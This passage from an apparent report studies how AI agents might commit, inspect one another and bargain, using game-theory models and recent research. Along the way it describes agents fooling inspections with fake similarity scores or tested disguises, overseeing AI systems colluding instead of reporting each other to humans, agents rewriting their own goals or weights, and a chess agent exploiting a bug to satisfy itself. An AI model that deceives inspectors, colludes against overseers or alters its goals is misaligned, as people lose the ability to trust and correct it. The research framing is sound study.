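The models were poor at judging whether to trust a similarity score. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were only random noise, so an agent could try to exploit partners like these with a made-up score. When models read each other's reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, they systematically rated it high. Attestation would make it harder to lie about which model is running, but two copies of one model with different instructions may still choose differently.

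### Whether the same model will act later

Attestation shows what is running at the moment of the check. Afterwards, the operator could send the decision to another model or add an instruction the inspector never saw, and the agent might be able to change itself. A commenter on *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* proposes that the agent bind itself to use the network the other side has checked, for example through a blockchain. A smart contract could release money only when it receives that network's decision and a proof that the network produced it. This would ensure that the checked network makes the decisions the contract covers, but the agent could still act freely elsewhere.

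### How reliable a check must be

Imperfect inspection can still be useful. Suppose one agent has bound itself to cooperate with any partner that passes its check and to defect against any that fails. An honest partner cooperates, passes the check and earns 3. A partner that defects while disguised as a cooperator earns 1 if caught and 5 otherwise. If the check catches it with probability *d*, it earns an average of 5(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 5 − 4*d*, which is more than an honest partner earns only if *d* is below 0.5.

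False alarms raise the share of deceivers the check must catch. If the check wrongly rejects 10% of honest partners, and a rejected partner has already cooperated and gets 0, honesty earns only 2.7 on average. The check must then catch about 58% of deceivers.

The check must catch a much larger share of deceivers when betrayal earns more. If betraying a cooperator earned 21 instead of 5, the check would have to catch 90% of deceivers, even if it raised no false alarms. If betrayal earned 101, it would have to catch 98%. A check that deters betrayal in routine trades may therefore fail in the rare deal where betrayal earns the most.

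Because *d* concerns partners that are trying to pass the check, the 88% accuracy that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured is not an estimate of it. A deceiver can test many disguises against its own copy of the inspecting model and use the one that works best. Repeating the check helps only if the errors are independent. Three independent checks that each catch 30% of deceivers would together catch about 66%, but a disguise that fools one copy of a model will probably fool the others.

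### When observation is noisy or costly

In that example, the inspecting agent had bound itself to act on the result. If the inspecting agent is not bound in this way, even a very accurate check may fail for a different reason. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) argued that a player who commits first loses the advantage if the other side observes the commitment with even slight noise.

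Huck and Müller (1998) illustrate the reasoning with a game in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*. The game's payoffs, listed with the leader's first, resemble those of two firms choosing how much to produce.

| | Follower produces little | Follower produces more |
|---|---|---|
| Leader produces a lot | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader produces a moderate amount | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

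If the firms choose at the same time, the leader does better with moderate output whatever the follower does. The follower therefore produces more, and the leader gets 3.20. If the follower can see the leader's choice, the leader commits to producing a lot, the follower cuts back, and the leader gets 4.80.

Now suppose the follower sees only a signal of the leader's output, which is wrong 1% of the time. A follower who is sure that the leader has chosen high output will treat a signal of moderate output as an error and cut back anyway. The leader can then switch to moderate output and get 6.40, so the follower had no reason to be sure. If each player must follow one definite plan, the only remaining equilibrium gives the leader 3.20.

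Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on ruling out random choices. This game also has an equilibrium in which the leader chooses high output 99% of the time. In 10,000 games, the leader would choose high output 9,900 times, and the signal would wrongly report moderate output in 99 of them. The leader would choose moderate output 100 times, and the signal would report it correctly in 99. A signal of moderate output is therefore right half the time, so the follower is indifferent between the two replies. The follower cuts back after about 49% of such signals, and the leader averages about 4.78, almost as much as with perfect observation. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that in games with several players, at least one outcome of the noiseless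 game also almost always survives small amounts of noise.

Huck and Müller tested the two predictions on students, with 20 leaders and 20 followers at each level of noise. With 1% noise, 13 of the 20 leaders chose high output in the first round and 19 did in the fifth. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. Commitment kept most of its value, as van Damme and Hurkens would predict, although players needed some practice when the noise was high.

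Like the follower, an agent that already trusts its partner completely would dismiss any alarm from an inspection as a mistake, which gives the partner a reason to cheat. Programs in program games avoid this problem because their response to what they read is fixed in advance.

A cost of observing the leader's action can undermine commitment as much as noise does. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if the follower must pay even a small cost to observe the leader's action, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the follower could not observe it. A follower who is confident about what the leader did has no reason to pay to check, and without checks the leader has no reason to keep the commitment. Commitment regains its value in models where players sometimes make mistakes, so the result may matter more for very capable agents than for people.

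The targets of threats may benefit if checking an agent takes a lot of effort. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that both sides of a trade want the inspection to succeed, whereas the target of a threat can refuse to take part in it. Extortionists would then have to rely on devices simple enough for the target to understand at a glance.

### What inspection gives away

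An AI that inspects another's code or weights may learn more than whether the other is honest. A seller who inspects a buyer's agent to confirm that it will pay may also find the highest price it would accept. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that once an agent shares its source code, the other side may be able to read its private information without disclosing anything in return.

Keeping quiet doesn't always protect an agent. If everyone knows that a country could prove its army was strong without any downside, observers will take a refusal as a sign of weakness. In many such settings, theory predicts that players will act as if everyone had disclosed everything. The prediction fails when the proof exposes something else, such as the weak point in DiGiovanni and Clifton's war example. Suppose the weak point is equally likely to be in either of two places, and the other country would gain 1 by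 attacking the right one and lose 2 by attacking the wrong one. Guessing would lose it 0.5 on average, so it would attack only if an inspection had revealed the weak point.

Conditional disclosure solves this problem in theory. An agent admits inspectors only if the other side is bound not to exploit what they find. In practice, agents need a way to compare commitments before either side reveals its secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents might keep the code for their strategy separate from their private information and show only the strategy. That may be feasible for conventional software, but a neural network may not keep the two separate.

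They also suggest that each agent place a copy of itself in a secure, sealed box, where the copies can read each other in full but cannot act on the outside world. The copies work out what each agent's commitments require and report only the resulting actions and permitted disclosures. If a copy tries to send out anything that another agent has refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents. No mediator makes any decisions, but both sides must trust the box, and attestation could help show that it runs the agreed software. The copies must also be able to understand each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained networks could do so unless their developers had coordinated beforehand.

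People may not always want AI agents to understand one another. Some safety methods have one AI system check another's work and report problems to humans. If both systems would prefer that neither report the other, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means colluding against the people who rely on them. Duclaux and colleagues therefore treat transparency between agents as something for a designer to control. The designer might give each system only limited access to the other, for example by letting it send questions but not see the weights.

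## Races to commit first

An agent that can inspect others can adapt to their commitments, but others may exploit this by committing early. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that capable AI agents could compete to commit before thinking carefully about what to commit to, with disastrous results for all of them.

### Why each side wants to move first

The argument applies to agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Kokotajlo describes them as both bullies and cowards. Such an agent makes a threat whenever it expects the target to give in and not retaliate. It also gives in to a credible threat if resisting would be worse for it, even when the other side created the danger to get its way. In the game of Chicken, it swerves if the other driver visibly throws out the steering wheel, so each driver wants to throw theirs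 out first.

The same thing can happen with the pie of 100. Suppose two agents can each lock in a demand of 60 or stay flexible. A flexible agent that meets a locked one takes the remaining 40, and two flexible agents split the pie evenly. Two locked agents get nothing, because neither can lower its demand.

| | Column stays flexible | Column locks in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Row stays flexible | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
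| Row locks in 60 | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

Row should lock in if it expects Column to stay flexible, and stay flexible if it expects Column to lock in. The game has two equilibria in which exactly one agent locks in, and the rules don't determine which one it will be. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent locks in with some probability *p*. Locking in earns 60(1 − *p*) on average, and staying flexible earns 40*p* + 50(1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* is 0.2, which gives each agent an average of 48. Both agents lock in 4% of the time and lose the whole pie.

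Collisions are much more common when the demands are larger. If locking in means demanding 80, a flexible agent that meets a locked one gets only 20. Each agent's probability of locking in rises to 0.6, so the agents collide 36% of the time. Each averages 32, although each would get 50 if neither could commit.

Who moves "first" in such a race depends, on Kokotajlo's account, on which commitments each agent has learned about by the time it makes its own choice. It has little to do with when the commitments were made. When Schelling's buyer and seller bargain by letter, a commitment posted on Monday has no advantage over one posted on Tuesday if neither letter has arrived. An agent can also lose to a commitment that doesn't exist yet. Suppose Row reads Column's code and correctly predicts that Column will lock in 60 next week. If Row adapts by planning to accept 40, Column has in effect moved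 first. Learning more can therefore hurt an agent that yields to the commitments it discovers.

### What economists found about clashing commitments

Vincent Crawford published the first formal analysis of this problem in 1982. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) describes its assumptions and reproduces its main result in a simpler form. Two players announce demands at the same time. If the demands clash, each player privately learns how much it would cost to back down, then either sticks to the demand or accepts what the other has offered. Backing down costs either nothing or more than the whole pie is worth, so a player with the high cost sticks to the demand.

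Dutta proves that if the chance of getting stuck is below one half, every equilibrium involves some risk of losing the pie, even though one might expect conflict to be most likely when players often get stuck. If the chance is higher, equilibria with conflict still exist, but the proof does not rule out a peaceful one.

An example shows why a small chance of getting stuck can encourage large demands. Suppose that each player has a 40% chance of getting stuck and that both plan to demand 50. One player considers demanding 70 instead:

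| Who gets stuck | Probability | Payoff to the player demanding 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | 16% | 0 |
| Only the player demanding 70 | 24% | 70 |
| Only the player demanding 50 | 24% | 50 |
| Neither player | 36% | 60 |

In the last case, both players back down and share what their offers left over, so the player gets 60. The player's average payoff is 50.4, slightly more than the 50 from an even split, which gives the player a reason to abandon the peaceful plan. If each player had an 80% chance of getting stuck, both would be stuck 64% of the time, and demanding 70 would earn only 21.6 on average.

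In 2008, Ellingsen and Miettinen reached the bleaker conclusion that both players will demand the entire pie. In their model, when demands conflict, chance determines whether each player sticks to their demand or backs down, with fixed probabilities. The size of a demand doesn't affect the chance that a player sticks to it, so neither has a reason to ask for less. If each player sticks 70% of the time, then 49% of the time both stick and get nothing.

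Dutta questions why a device would force a player to back down regardless of what the other player did. In Dutta's model, the cost of backing down can take any value in a range, and both players learn the costs almost exactly before deciding whether to concede. A greedy demand then tends to backfire, because it leaves the other player too little to make conceding worthwhile. If both players face the same uncertain cost, bargaining never breaks down.

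*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) extends this reasoning to bargaining over many rounds, where players lose more the further they back down. Suppose two players are dividing 100 and lose 1 for each unit they concede. If both demand 60, their demands overlap by 20, and a player who concedes gets 40 − 20 = 20. If both demand 80, the overlap is 60 and conceding yields 20 − 60 = −40, so neither concedes and they go on to another round. Players agree immediately if they would abandon any plan that both wanted to replace. In some other equilibria, they begin with extreme demands and soften them over time.

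A commitment might also expire. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) studies commitments that lapse at random moments. Both sides start with incompatible demands and wait until one side's commitment lapses, then reach a deal. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the terms are.

These models suggest that the danger depends on how an AI agent binds itself. A demand locked into software resembles the device in Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 model, because the lock either takes effect or fails regardless of the demand's size. A deposit leaves more room for a settlement, because the other side can offer the agent enough to make up for losing it. The danger also depends on the number of bargainers and the voting rule. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that an inefficient equilibrium always exists if a deal needs everyone's consent, but that every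 equilibrium is efficient under majority rule.

People seem to demand less when they commit than these models predict. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had pairs divide 12 euros. One player proposed a split and the other set the smallest share they would accept. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first make a binding, visible commitment to a minimum share. In theory, the responder should have demanded 10 euros, leaving the proposer with the 2 they would get without a deal. Responders instead committed to about half, and when both players could commit at the same time, they stayed even closer to half.

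By the late rounds, pairs in both versions with commitments lost almost none of the money, while pairs without them still lost a significant amount. Commitment therefore helped these players, apparently because they cared about reciprocity and equal opportunity and because an even split was easy to recognise. Agents trained only to maximise their own payoffs might not share these concerns, and many disputes have no obvious even split.

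### Delays and conditional commitments

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, applied this problem to AI agents in an April 2026 research agenda. In its example, two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in before either sees the other's commitment.

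The longer verification takes, the more often both AIs will lock in. Suppose each AI will lock in at a random moment during a ten-hour period, unless it has already verified that the other has done so. If verification takes an hour, both will lock in 19% of the time. If it takes six minutes, both will do so about 2% of the time. But an AI that wanted to win would do better to lock in at the very start than at a random moment. If both lock in within the first hour, a check that takes an hour will always finish too late to prevent this.

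Conditional commitments worked well in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they may only partly solve this problem. Each AI could commit to demanding 60 unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible demand. If both have made this commitment, they split evenly and get 50 each. If the other has locked in 60 unconditionally, the AI accepts 40.

However, the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that an AI may expect others to exploit its willingness to back down. The payoffs in the example support this worry. A conditional AI gets 50 against another conditional AI and 40 against an unconditional one, the same as a flexible agent in the table. An AI that locks in 60 unconditionally still gets 60 against a conditional AI. The choice between conditional and unconditional commitments is therefore the same game as the original.

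An AI could use a tougher condition, such as accepting an even split and refusing anything worse. This deters a partner from demanding more than half if the partner learns of the policy before choosing its demand. But if the partner has already committed to demanding 60, the two commitments conflict. Tennenholtz's programs have the same weakness when their developers write different plans.

### Whether capable agents would avoid the race

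Agents intelligent enough to use such devices should see the danger and might decide to wait. Kokotajlo agrees that they would have reason to think longer, but argues that the chance to influence others would still push them to commit earlier than is best for the group. He compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing a growing pot or taking the larger share, which ends the game. Both could do well by passing for a long time, but each wants to take just before the other does. An opening player who reasons backwards from the last turn will therefore take the larger share immediately.

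Agents might try to avoid the problem by making only commitments that sound reasonable, such as punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share. In Kokotajlo's example, two advanced AIs rewrite themselves to do this, but they have slightly different ideas of fairness. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get.

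These ideas can conflict even when both agents are sincere. Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 units of computing power, and one of them can use no more than 50. The Nash solution gives each AI 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives 33.3 to the AI with the 50-unit limit and 66.7 to the other, so each gets two-thirds of the most it could use. If each AI insists on the solution that favours it, their demands total 116.7 units, and each sees the other as a bully it has committed to punishing.

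Reputation often keeps people from making or giving in to threats. Kokotajlo accepts that even a child who cared only about consequences would refuse to hand over lunch money if paying would bring the bully back. But reputation offers less protection when one encounter matters more than all later ones, or when an agent doesn't expect to live among others powerful enough to exploit its weakness. Some AIs might also be harder to retaliate against than people, and an AI could commit itself to lasting revenge just by changing its code.

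Some decision theorists argue that a well-designed agent would ignore threats. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best before learning the details of its situation, then sticks to it whatever it learns. If refusing threats discourages others from making them, the agent refuses even when giving in would now leave it better off. Kokotajlo replies that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so agents have a reason to do it early, when they still know little about the other agents they will face.

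Refusing also deters only threateners who expect it. Suppose a threatener gains 100 if the target gives in and loses 50 by carrying out the threat if the target refuses. If the threatener must commit to the threat before learning which kind of target it faces, it gains on average as long as more than a third of targets give in. If half give in, threatening is still worthwhile on average, but each time a target refuses, the target suffers the threatened harm and the threatener loses 50.

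### A proposal to commit before looking

The April 2025 essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argues that distant agents that bargain by simulating each other don't need to rush to commit. An agent only has to finish its commitment before it looks at the other's. It can think for as long as it likes, as long as it doesn't predict the other's demand in the meantime.

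Neither agent would then have to adapt to the other's demand, but their demands could still add up to more than the whole. The essay therefore proposes punishments that grow with the overlap. In its example, each agent demands 51% of a pie. If the other takes more than 49%, the agent destroys the excess. It then destroys another half a percentage point of the other's share for each point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each round of punishment reduces both shares and so triggers a smaller round, until each agent is left with 47% and they have wasted 6% of the pie instead of all of it.

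The extra punishment discourages agents from gambling on a large demand. Without it, an agent would lose nothing by demanding 70%. The other agent would destroy only what the first took above 49%, so the first would still get 49%, and might get 70% if the other happened to ask for only 30%.

The author soon gave the argument a 75% chance of being right, then reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent could improve its policy by adding an exception for partners that had locked in an extreme demand without knowing about the exception. The agent would yield to those partners and avoid a ruinous fight. In the essay's model, the exception would not encourage extreme demands, because it applies only to partners that didn't know about it. But if agents add the exception, locking in an extreme demand without first looking at the other agent's policy pays off, and the race may return.

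The author still thinks graded punishment could stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster. The example supports this only for small overlaps. Under the same rule, demands of 60% would leave each side with 20%, and demands of about 67% would leave both with nothing, so agents that guess badly about each other would still do great damage.

### Safe Pareto improvements and surrogate goals

Agents could reduce the harm from incompatible demands instead of trying to prevent them. A safe Pareto improvement is a rule *f* that changes how agents bargain. It replaces each combination of strategies *s* with another combination, *f*(*s*), that gives every agent at least as high a payoff. The agents don't have to agree on a fair split, which the AIs with different ideas of fairness couldn't do.

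A surrogate goal is one way to achieve this. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the following year. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) explain it with an example in which Bob, a business owner whose AI agent makes decisions for him, has a rival called Alice.

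1. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market.
2. Before any such threat arises, Bob gives his agent an additional goal. It must care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing her from spending $100 on the advertisements.
3. Alice can now threaten to burn her money instead. This costs her the same and is just as likely to make the agent give in.
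4. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she loses $100 but Bob's business suffers no harm.

Suppose the agent gives in to either threat 60% of the time, leaving the market costs Bob $300, and the advertisements would cost him $500. Under the original threat, Bob loses $380 on average, of which $200 comes from the 40% chance that the advertisements run. The surrogate threat removes that $200, so he loses $180 on average, while Alice's prospects are unchanged. If Bob had instead ordered his agent never to give in, Alice would have been worse off and might have raced to commit before he did.

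Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, since both work equally well for her. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore proposes making the successor care slightly more about the surrogate goal than about the original one. Alice would then be slightly more likely to succeed by threatening to burn money. But if she suspects that the agent doesn't really mind her burning money, she will go back to the advertisements.

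Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow such a goal, using 101 scenarios that each paired an ordinary threat with an equally costly surrogate threat. They tried instructions in the prompt, fine-tuning (further training on examples) and a three-step procedure. In the procedure, one call to the model detects a surrogate threat, a second rewrites it as an ordinary one, and a third responds to the rewritten version without access to the original. Withholding the original matters because a model may be less likely to give in if its input shows that the threat is harmless.

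Fine-tuning and a version of the three-step procedure matched the models' responses to ordinary threats about equally well, and both did much better than a simple prompt. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects, such as trying to stop people from wasting money when nobody had made a threat. The experiment measured how the threatened agent responded when it could only give in or refuse. It did not show that a real threatener would believe in the goal and choose the harmless threat.

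### Renegotiating after a failure

Another type of safe Pareto improvement lets agents keep their original demands but gives them a less destructive way to handle incompatible ones. A renegotiation program first checks whether the other side is also using one. If not, it follows its original strategy. If so, it makes its original demand, and if the two sides' demands are incompatible, it proposes an alternative to the planned conflict. The agents adopt the alternative if their proposals match.

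In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs, they make the same demands and still fail to agree, but both propose to fight for control without the device. A simulated war could replace the fighting if both AIs were bound to honour the result.

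Agents could disagree about which alternative to adopt, much as they disagreed about the pie. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows that this need not undo all the benefits. Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player prefers to use renegotiation and to accept alternatives at least down to the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. Each player is then guaranteed at least that payoff, and the paper proves that renegotiation cannot guarantee more.

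In the pie game, this guarantee doesn't help, because a player's worst efficient outcome is that the other takes all 100, which leaves the player with 0, the same as a collision. But if a collision started a war that left each side with −50, renegotiation could raise each side's payoff to 0. Safe Pareto improvements of this kind can limit the harm from a destructive conflict, but they don't ensure that agents agree on how to share the gains.

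### When agents would adopt them

A safe Pareto improvement helps everyone if they keep their original strategies. However, agents that expect conflict to do less damage may choose more aggressive strategies. The example of locking in 60 shows how this could cancel the benefit, this time with a war in which each side loses 50 when their demands conflict.

| | Chance that each agent locks in | Chance of a collision | Average payoff |
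|---|---|---|---|
| War, −50 each | 10% | 1% | 49 |
| Renegotiation to 0, same strategies | 10% | 1% | 49.5 |
| Renegotiation to 0, strategies adjusted | 20% | 4% | 48 |

Renegotiation raises the average payoff from 49 to 49.5 if the agents lock in as often as before. But locking in is now less risky, so they do it more often, and in the new equilibrium both average less than they did when a collision meant war.

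The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses two conditions intended to prevent this. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands whether or not its partner takes part in the improvement. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demands as it would if it had known from the start that its partner would not take part. An agent that demands 60% from everyone meets the participation condition, but it violates the foreknowledge condition if it would have demanded only 50% when expecting no renegotiation. The agents in the last row of the table similarly lock in more often because they expect renegotiation. The center considers it an open question which condition partners would insist on.

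DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé's proof also assumes that agents commit independently and do not expect partners who refuse renegotiation to bargain harder against agents who accept it. Each agent must be able to verify how the other would have behaved against a different program. This is possible in principle for short programs but much harder for language models, because nobody can yet work out such behavior from their weights. Surrogate goals might avoid this difficulty if partners needed to verify only that an agent's goals had changed and that the agent was making all the decisions.

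Even if the conditions hold, it isn't clear that agents would choose a safe Pareto improvement over every other strategy. Oesterheld has pointed out that new strategies can make everyone better off than their default strategies would without being the best available. Bob, for example, might do better if he could convince Alice that his agent would never give in. If Alice reasons the same way and commits to carrying out her threats, they are back in a commitment race.

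An agent may also need to adopt a surrogate goal before it makes other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has the surrogate goal cares whether someone carries out a surrogate threat, so it has a reason to keep its demands moderate. If it sets its demands before adopting the goal, it can ask for more, knowing that a failed negotiation won't harm anything it currently cares about. Its partners may then refuse to take part.

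The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements on their own, but worries that the AIs or their developers could rule these out by mistake. For instance, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, a sensible precaution against misaligned goals. But if a war between AIs had wiped out humanity, nobody could approve a surrogate goal. The center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any humans, though the developer would then have to trust the AI to judge when that was true.

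## Self-modification and the creation of successors

A surrogate goal changes what an agent cares about so that others will treat it differently. In the experiment by Oesterheld and colleagues, people made that change through prompts and fine-tuning. An agent capable of self-modification could make the change itself. It could bind itself to a promise by rewriting its goals, or the rule it uses to make decisions, so that it wants to keep the promise. It could also escape the promise by changing back once the other side had acted.

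### A penalty inside the agent

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting on a cooperator earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. Suppose an agent rewrites itself to count a loss of 3 whenever it defects on a cooperator. It now values that outcome at 2. If both agents make the change, they value the outcomes as follows:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Row defects | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

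Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium. The loss works like a fine in a contract, except that nobody has to collect it. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because an agent that expects the other to defect gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The change doesn't leave an agent open to exploitation if it can see the other's goals. Against an unmodified agent, which always defects, it also defects and gets 1, as before.

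If the agents can't see each other's goals, an agent can gain by not modifying itself. Suppose Column has modified itself and trusts that Row has too. If Row has kept its old goals, it defects and gets 5 instead of 3. Column can work this out, so it has no reason to trust Row.

### Why an agent would change its own goals

A well-known argument holds that a capable agent would protect its goals. An agent that wants paperclips will judge any new goal by how many paperclips would result, and a version of itself that wanted something else would usually make fewer. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this argument and proves that an agent able to change itself in any way at any time will leave its goals essentially alone, provided that it foresees the effects of each change and judges them by its current goals.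 Agents that don't meet these conditions may change their goals. In one example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to give itself a goal that is always perfectly satisfied.

The proof assumes that the environment doesn't respond to the agent's changes to itself. A bargaining partner who can inspect the agent does respond to them, so the conclusion may not hold. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an agent might then change its goals because doing so serves its old ones. Suppose a paperclip maximiser can make 100 paperclips alone. If it visibly comes to value thumbtacks equally, a thumbtack maximiser will work with it, and together they can make 150 of each. An agent that cares only about paperclips should therefore change its goals, because the change produces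 50 more paperclips.

The same method can support threats and hard bargaining. For example, an agent could rewrite itself to hate receiving less than 80% of a pot. If both sides did this, their demands would be incompatible, as in any other commitment race.

An agent doesn't always gain by making itself honest, either. In an example from Miller and colleagues, an agent defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the surrounding fields if they can't tell which it is. If everyone knows that the agent lies, its claims carry no information and the attackers always raid. If everyone knows that it can't lie, it will announce when the castle is strong, so its silence reveals a weak one. If the agent loses 20 from a raid and 100 from the castle's destruction, the liar always loses 20, while the honest agent loses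 50 on average. But once others know that an agent could make itself honest, they may take its refusal as a sign of dishonesty.

A series of sensible changes can also defeat the original goal. Suppose the two allies that now value paperclips and thumbtacks equally meet a more powerful agent that likes thumbtacks and hates paperclips. This agent threatens war unless they adopt its goals. By their current goals, the extra thumbtacks from peace may outweigh the lost paperclips, so they agree, and the former paperclip maximiser is now committed to ridding the universe of paperclips. It could have prevented this by adding a rule against later changes that its original goal would reject. However, the original agent would also want its successor to be able to drop the new goal whenever doing so served the old one, and partners who noticed such an escape clause would trust the change less.

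Miller and colleagues expect fierce competition to push agents to change their goals further. If one agent gives 50% of its concern to not betraying its allies and another gives 51%, others will prefer the second as an ally, all else being equal. Agents that depend on allies to survive could keep raising this share to compete with one another until little of their original goals remained. They would do better to agree on a limit, but each could gain by secretly exceeding it for one particular partner.

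### What delegation does to rival firms

Company owners can achieve something similar by paying a manager to pursue a different goal from their own. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) studies two firms whose owners care only about profit but can reward their managers for a mixture of profit and sales revenue. A manager rewarded for sales produces more, and a rival manager who knows this produces less.

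To apply their formulas, suppose each unit costs 30 to make and the market price is 90 minus the firms' total output. The table shows each firm's profit when its manager either maximises profit alone or puts 60% of the weight on profit and 40% on sales. Both owners choose the 60/40 mixture in the model's equilibrium. The row firm's profit comes first.

| | Column's manager maximises profit | Column's manager also values sales |
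|---|---|---|
| Row's manager maximises profit | 400, 400 | 256, 448 |
| Row's manager also values sales | 448, 256 | 288, 288 |

Each owner does better by rewarding sales, whatever the other does, so both do it and each earns 288 instead of 400. Customers benefit because the price falls from 50 to 42. If firms selling different products compete by setting prices instead, owners pay managers to keep sales low, because a higher price at one firm encourages the other to raise its price too. *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (Sklivas, 1987) likewise found that delegation makes quantity competition fiercer and price competition more like collusion. Being able to send an agent with different goals can therefore help or harm the principals, and when it helps them it may harm everyone else.

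Fershtman and Judd assume that managers know each other's contracts and that owners rarely change them. Katz's *Game-Playing Agents* (1991) asks whether a contract can still act as a commitment when rivals can't see it. It can't if everyone knows that the owner and the agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and that some contract would solve the ordinary problems of employing an agent. Katz thinks these conditions usually fail, and that terms written for ordinary reasons may then also commit the agent. For example, if a firm has to pay commission to make its salespeople work, rivals who haven't seen the contracts can still expect the salespeople to push for sales.

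The owner's ability to intervene later can also undo the commitment. *Commitments with Third Parties* shows that hiring an agent helps only if the owner can cut off communication with the agent, or between the agent and the opponent. If all three can keep talking, they will bargain again after the owner signs the contract, and the owner does no better than without an agent. An owner who can send an AI negotiator a new prompt mid-negotiation has not cut off communication. By contrast, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes experiments in which people had an autonomous agent play for them and could not change course during the game. Delegation worked as a commitment there, partly because it kept players from reacting emotionally to what others did.

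### Goals that spread through selection

Visible goals can also spread without any agent choosing to adopt them. In 2007, the economists Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya studied populations in which agents act on their preferences but reproduce according to their real payoffs. As *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* explains, they found that if any preferences are possible, only efficient behaviour can be stable. Suppose everyone defects and earns 1. A few newcomers who cooperate only with their own kind earn 1 against the natives and 3 against each other, so they spread. The same work shows that preferences that take account of others are no longer the only stable outcome if agents can also commit to a fixed action whatever they believe about their partner.

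Agents can sometimes sustain cooperation even if they rarely observe each other's goals. If two newcomers recognise each other in only 1% of their meetings and defect in the rest, they earn an average of 1.02, still slightly more than the natives. But *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) shows that vague signals don't have this effect, however often agents receive them. When newcomers are scarce, almost every partner who seems to be one is really a native, and cooperating with a native earns 0. Occasional thorough inspections could therefore support cooperation between AI agents better than frequent vague signals.

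### What systems can change in late 2026

Researchers have discussed self-modifying programs for decades. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003 that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change would improve its expected results. Today's systems rely on tests instead of proofs. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes one line of work that lets agents modify their code, prompts or workflows and keeps the changes that raise benchmark scores. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that in simpler systems that only improve prompts, people write the improvement code and the agent can't alter it.

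Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, removed that restriction. Each agent was a program with one part that solved tasks and another that proposed changes to the agent, and the agent could rewrite both parts. The system tested each new version and added it to an archive, from which it chose versions to modify next. After 100 rounds, the score for predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers had risen from 0 to 0.71 in the median run. Part of this gain came from learning to answer in the required format, which the first agent couldn't do. The agents also gave themselves persistent memory and ways to track their performance.

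In November, Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, reported that a model had improved itself by editing its weights without any training. They gave a 27-billion-parameter model access to its weights, its graded answers to maths problems and a limited number of test runs. It examined its internal activity, wrote short programs to change some of the weights, and tested the results. In the first eight sessions that included an extra check before submission, it submitted three edits and withdrew the rest. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, mostly because fewer answers ran past the length limit. Smaller models in the same family either made no edits or made themselves much worse.

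People still controlled most of the process in all these systems:

| System | What the agent can change | What people keep fixed | What decides which changes stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt improvers | Prompts | The code that improves them | That code |
| Zhang and colleagues | Its code, including how it proposes changes | The underlying model and the tests | Test scores and, in the main experiments, a selection rule written by people |
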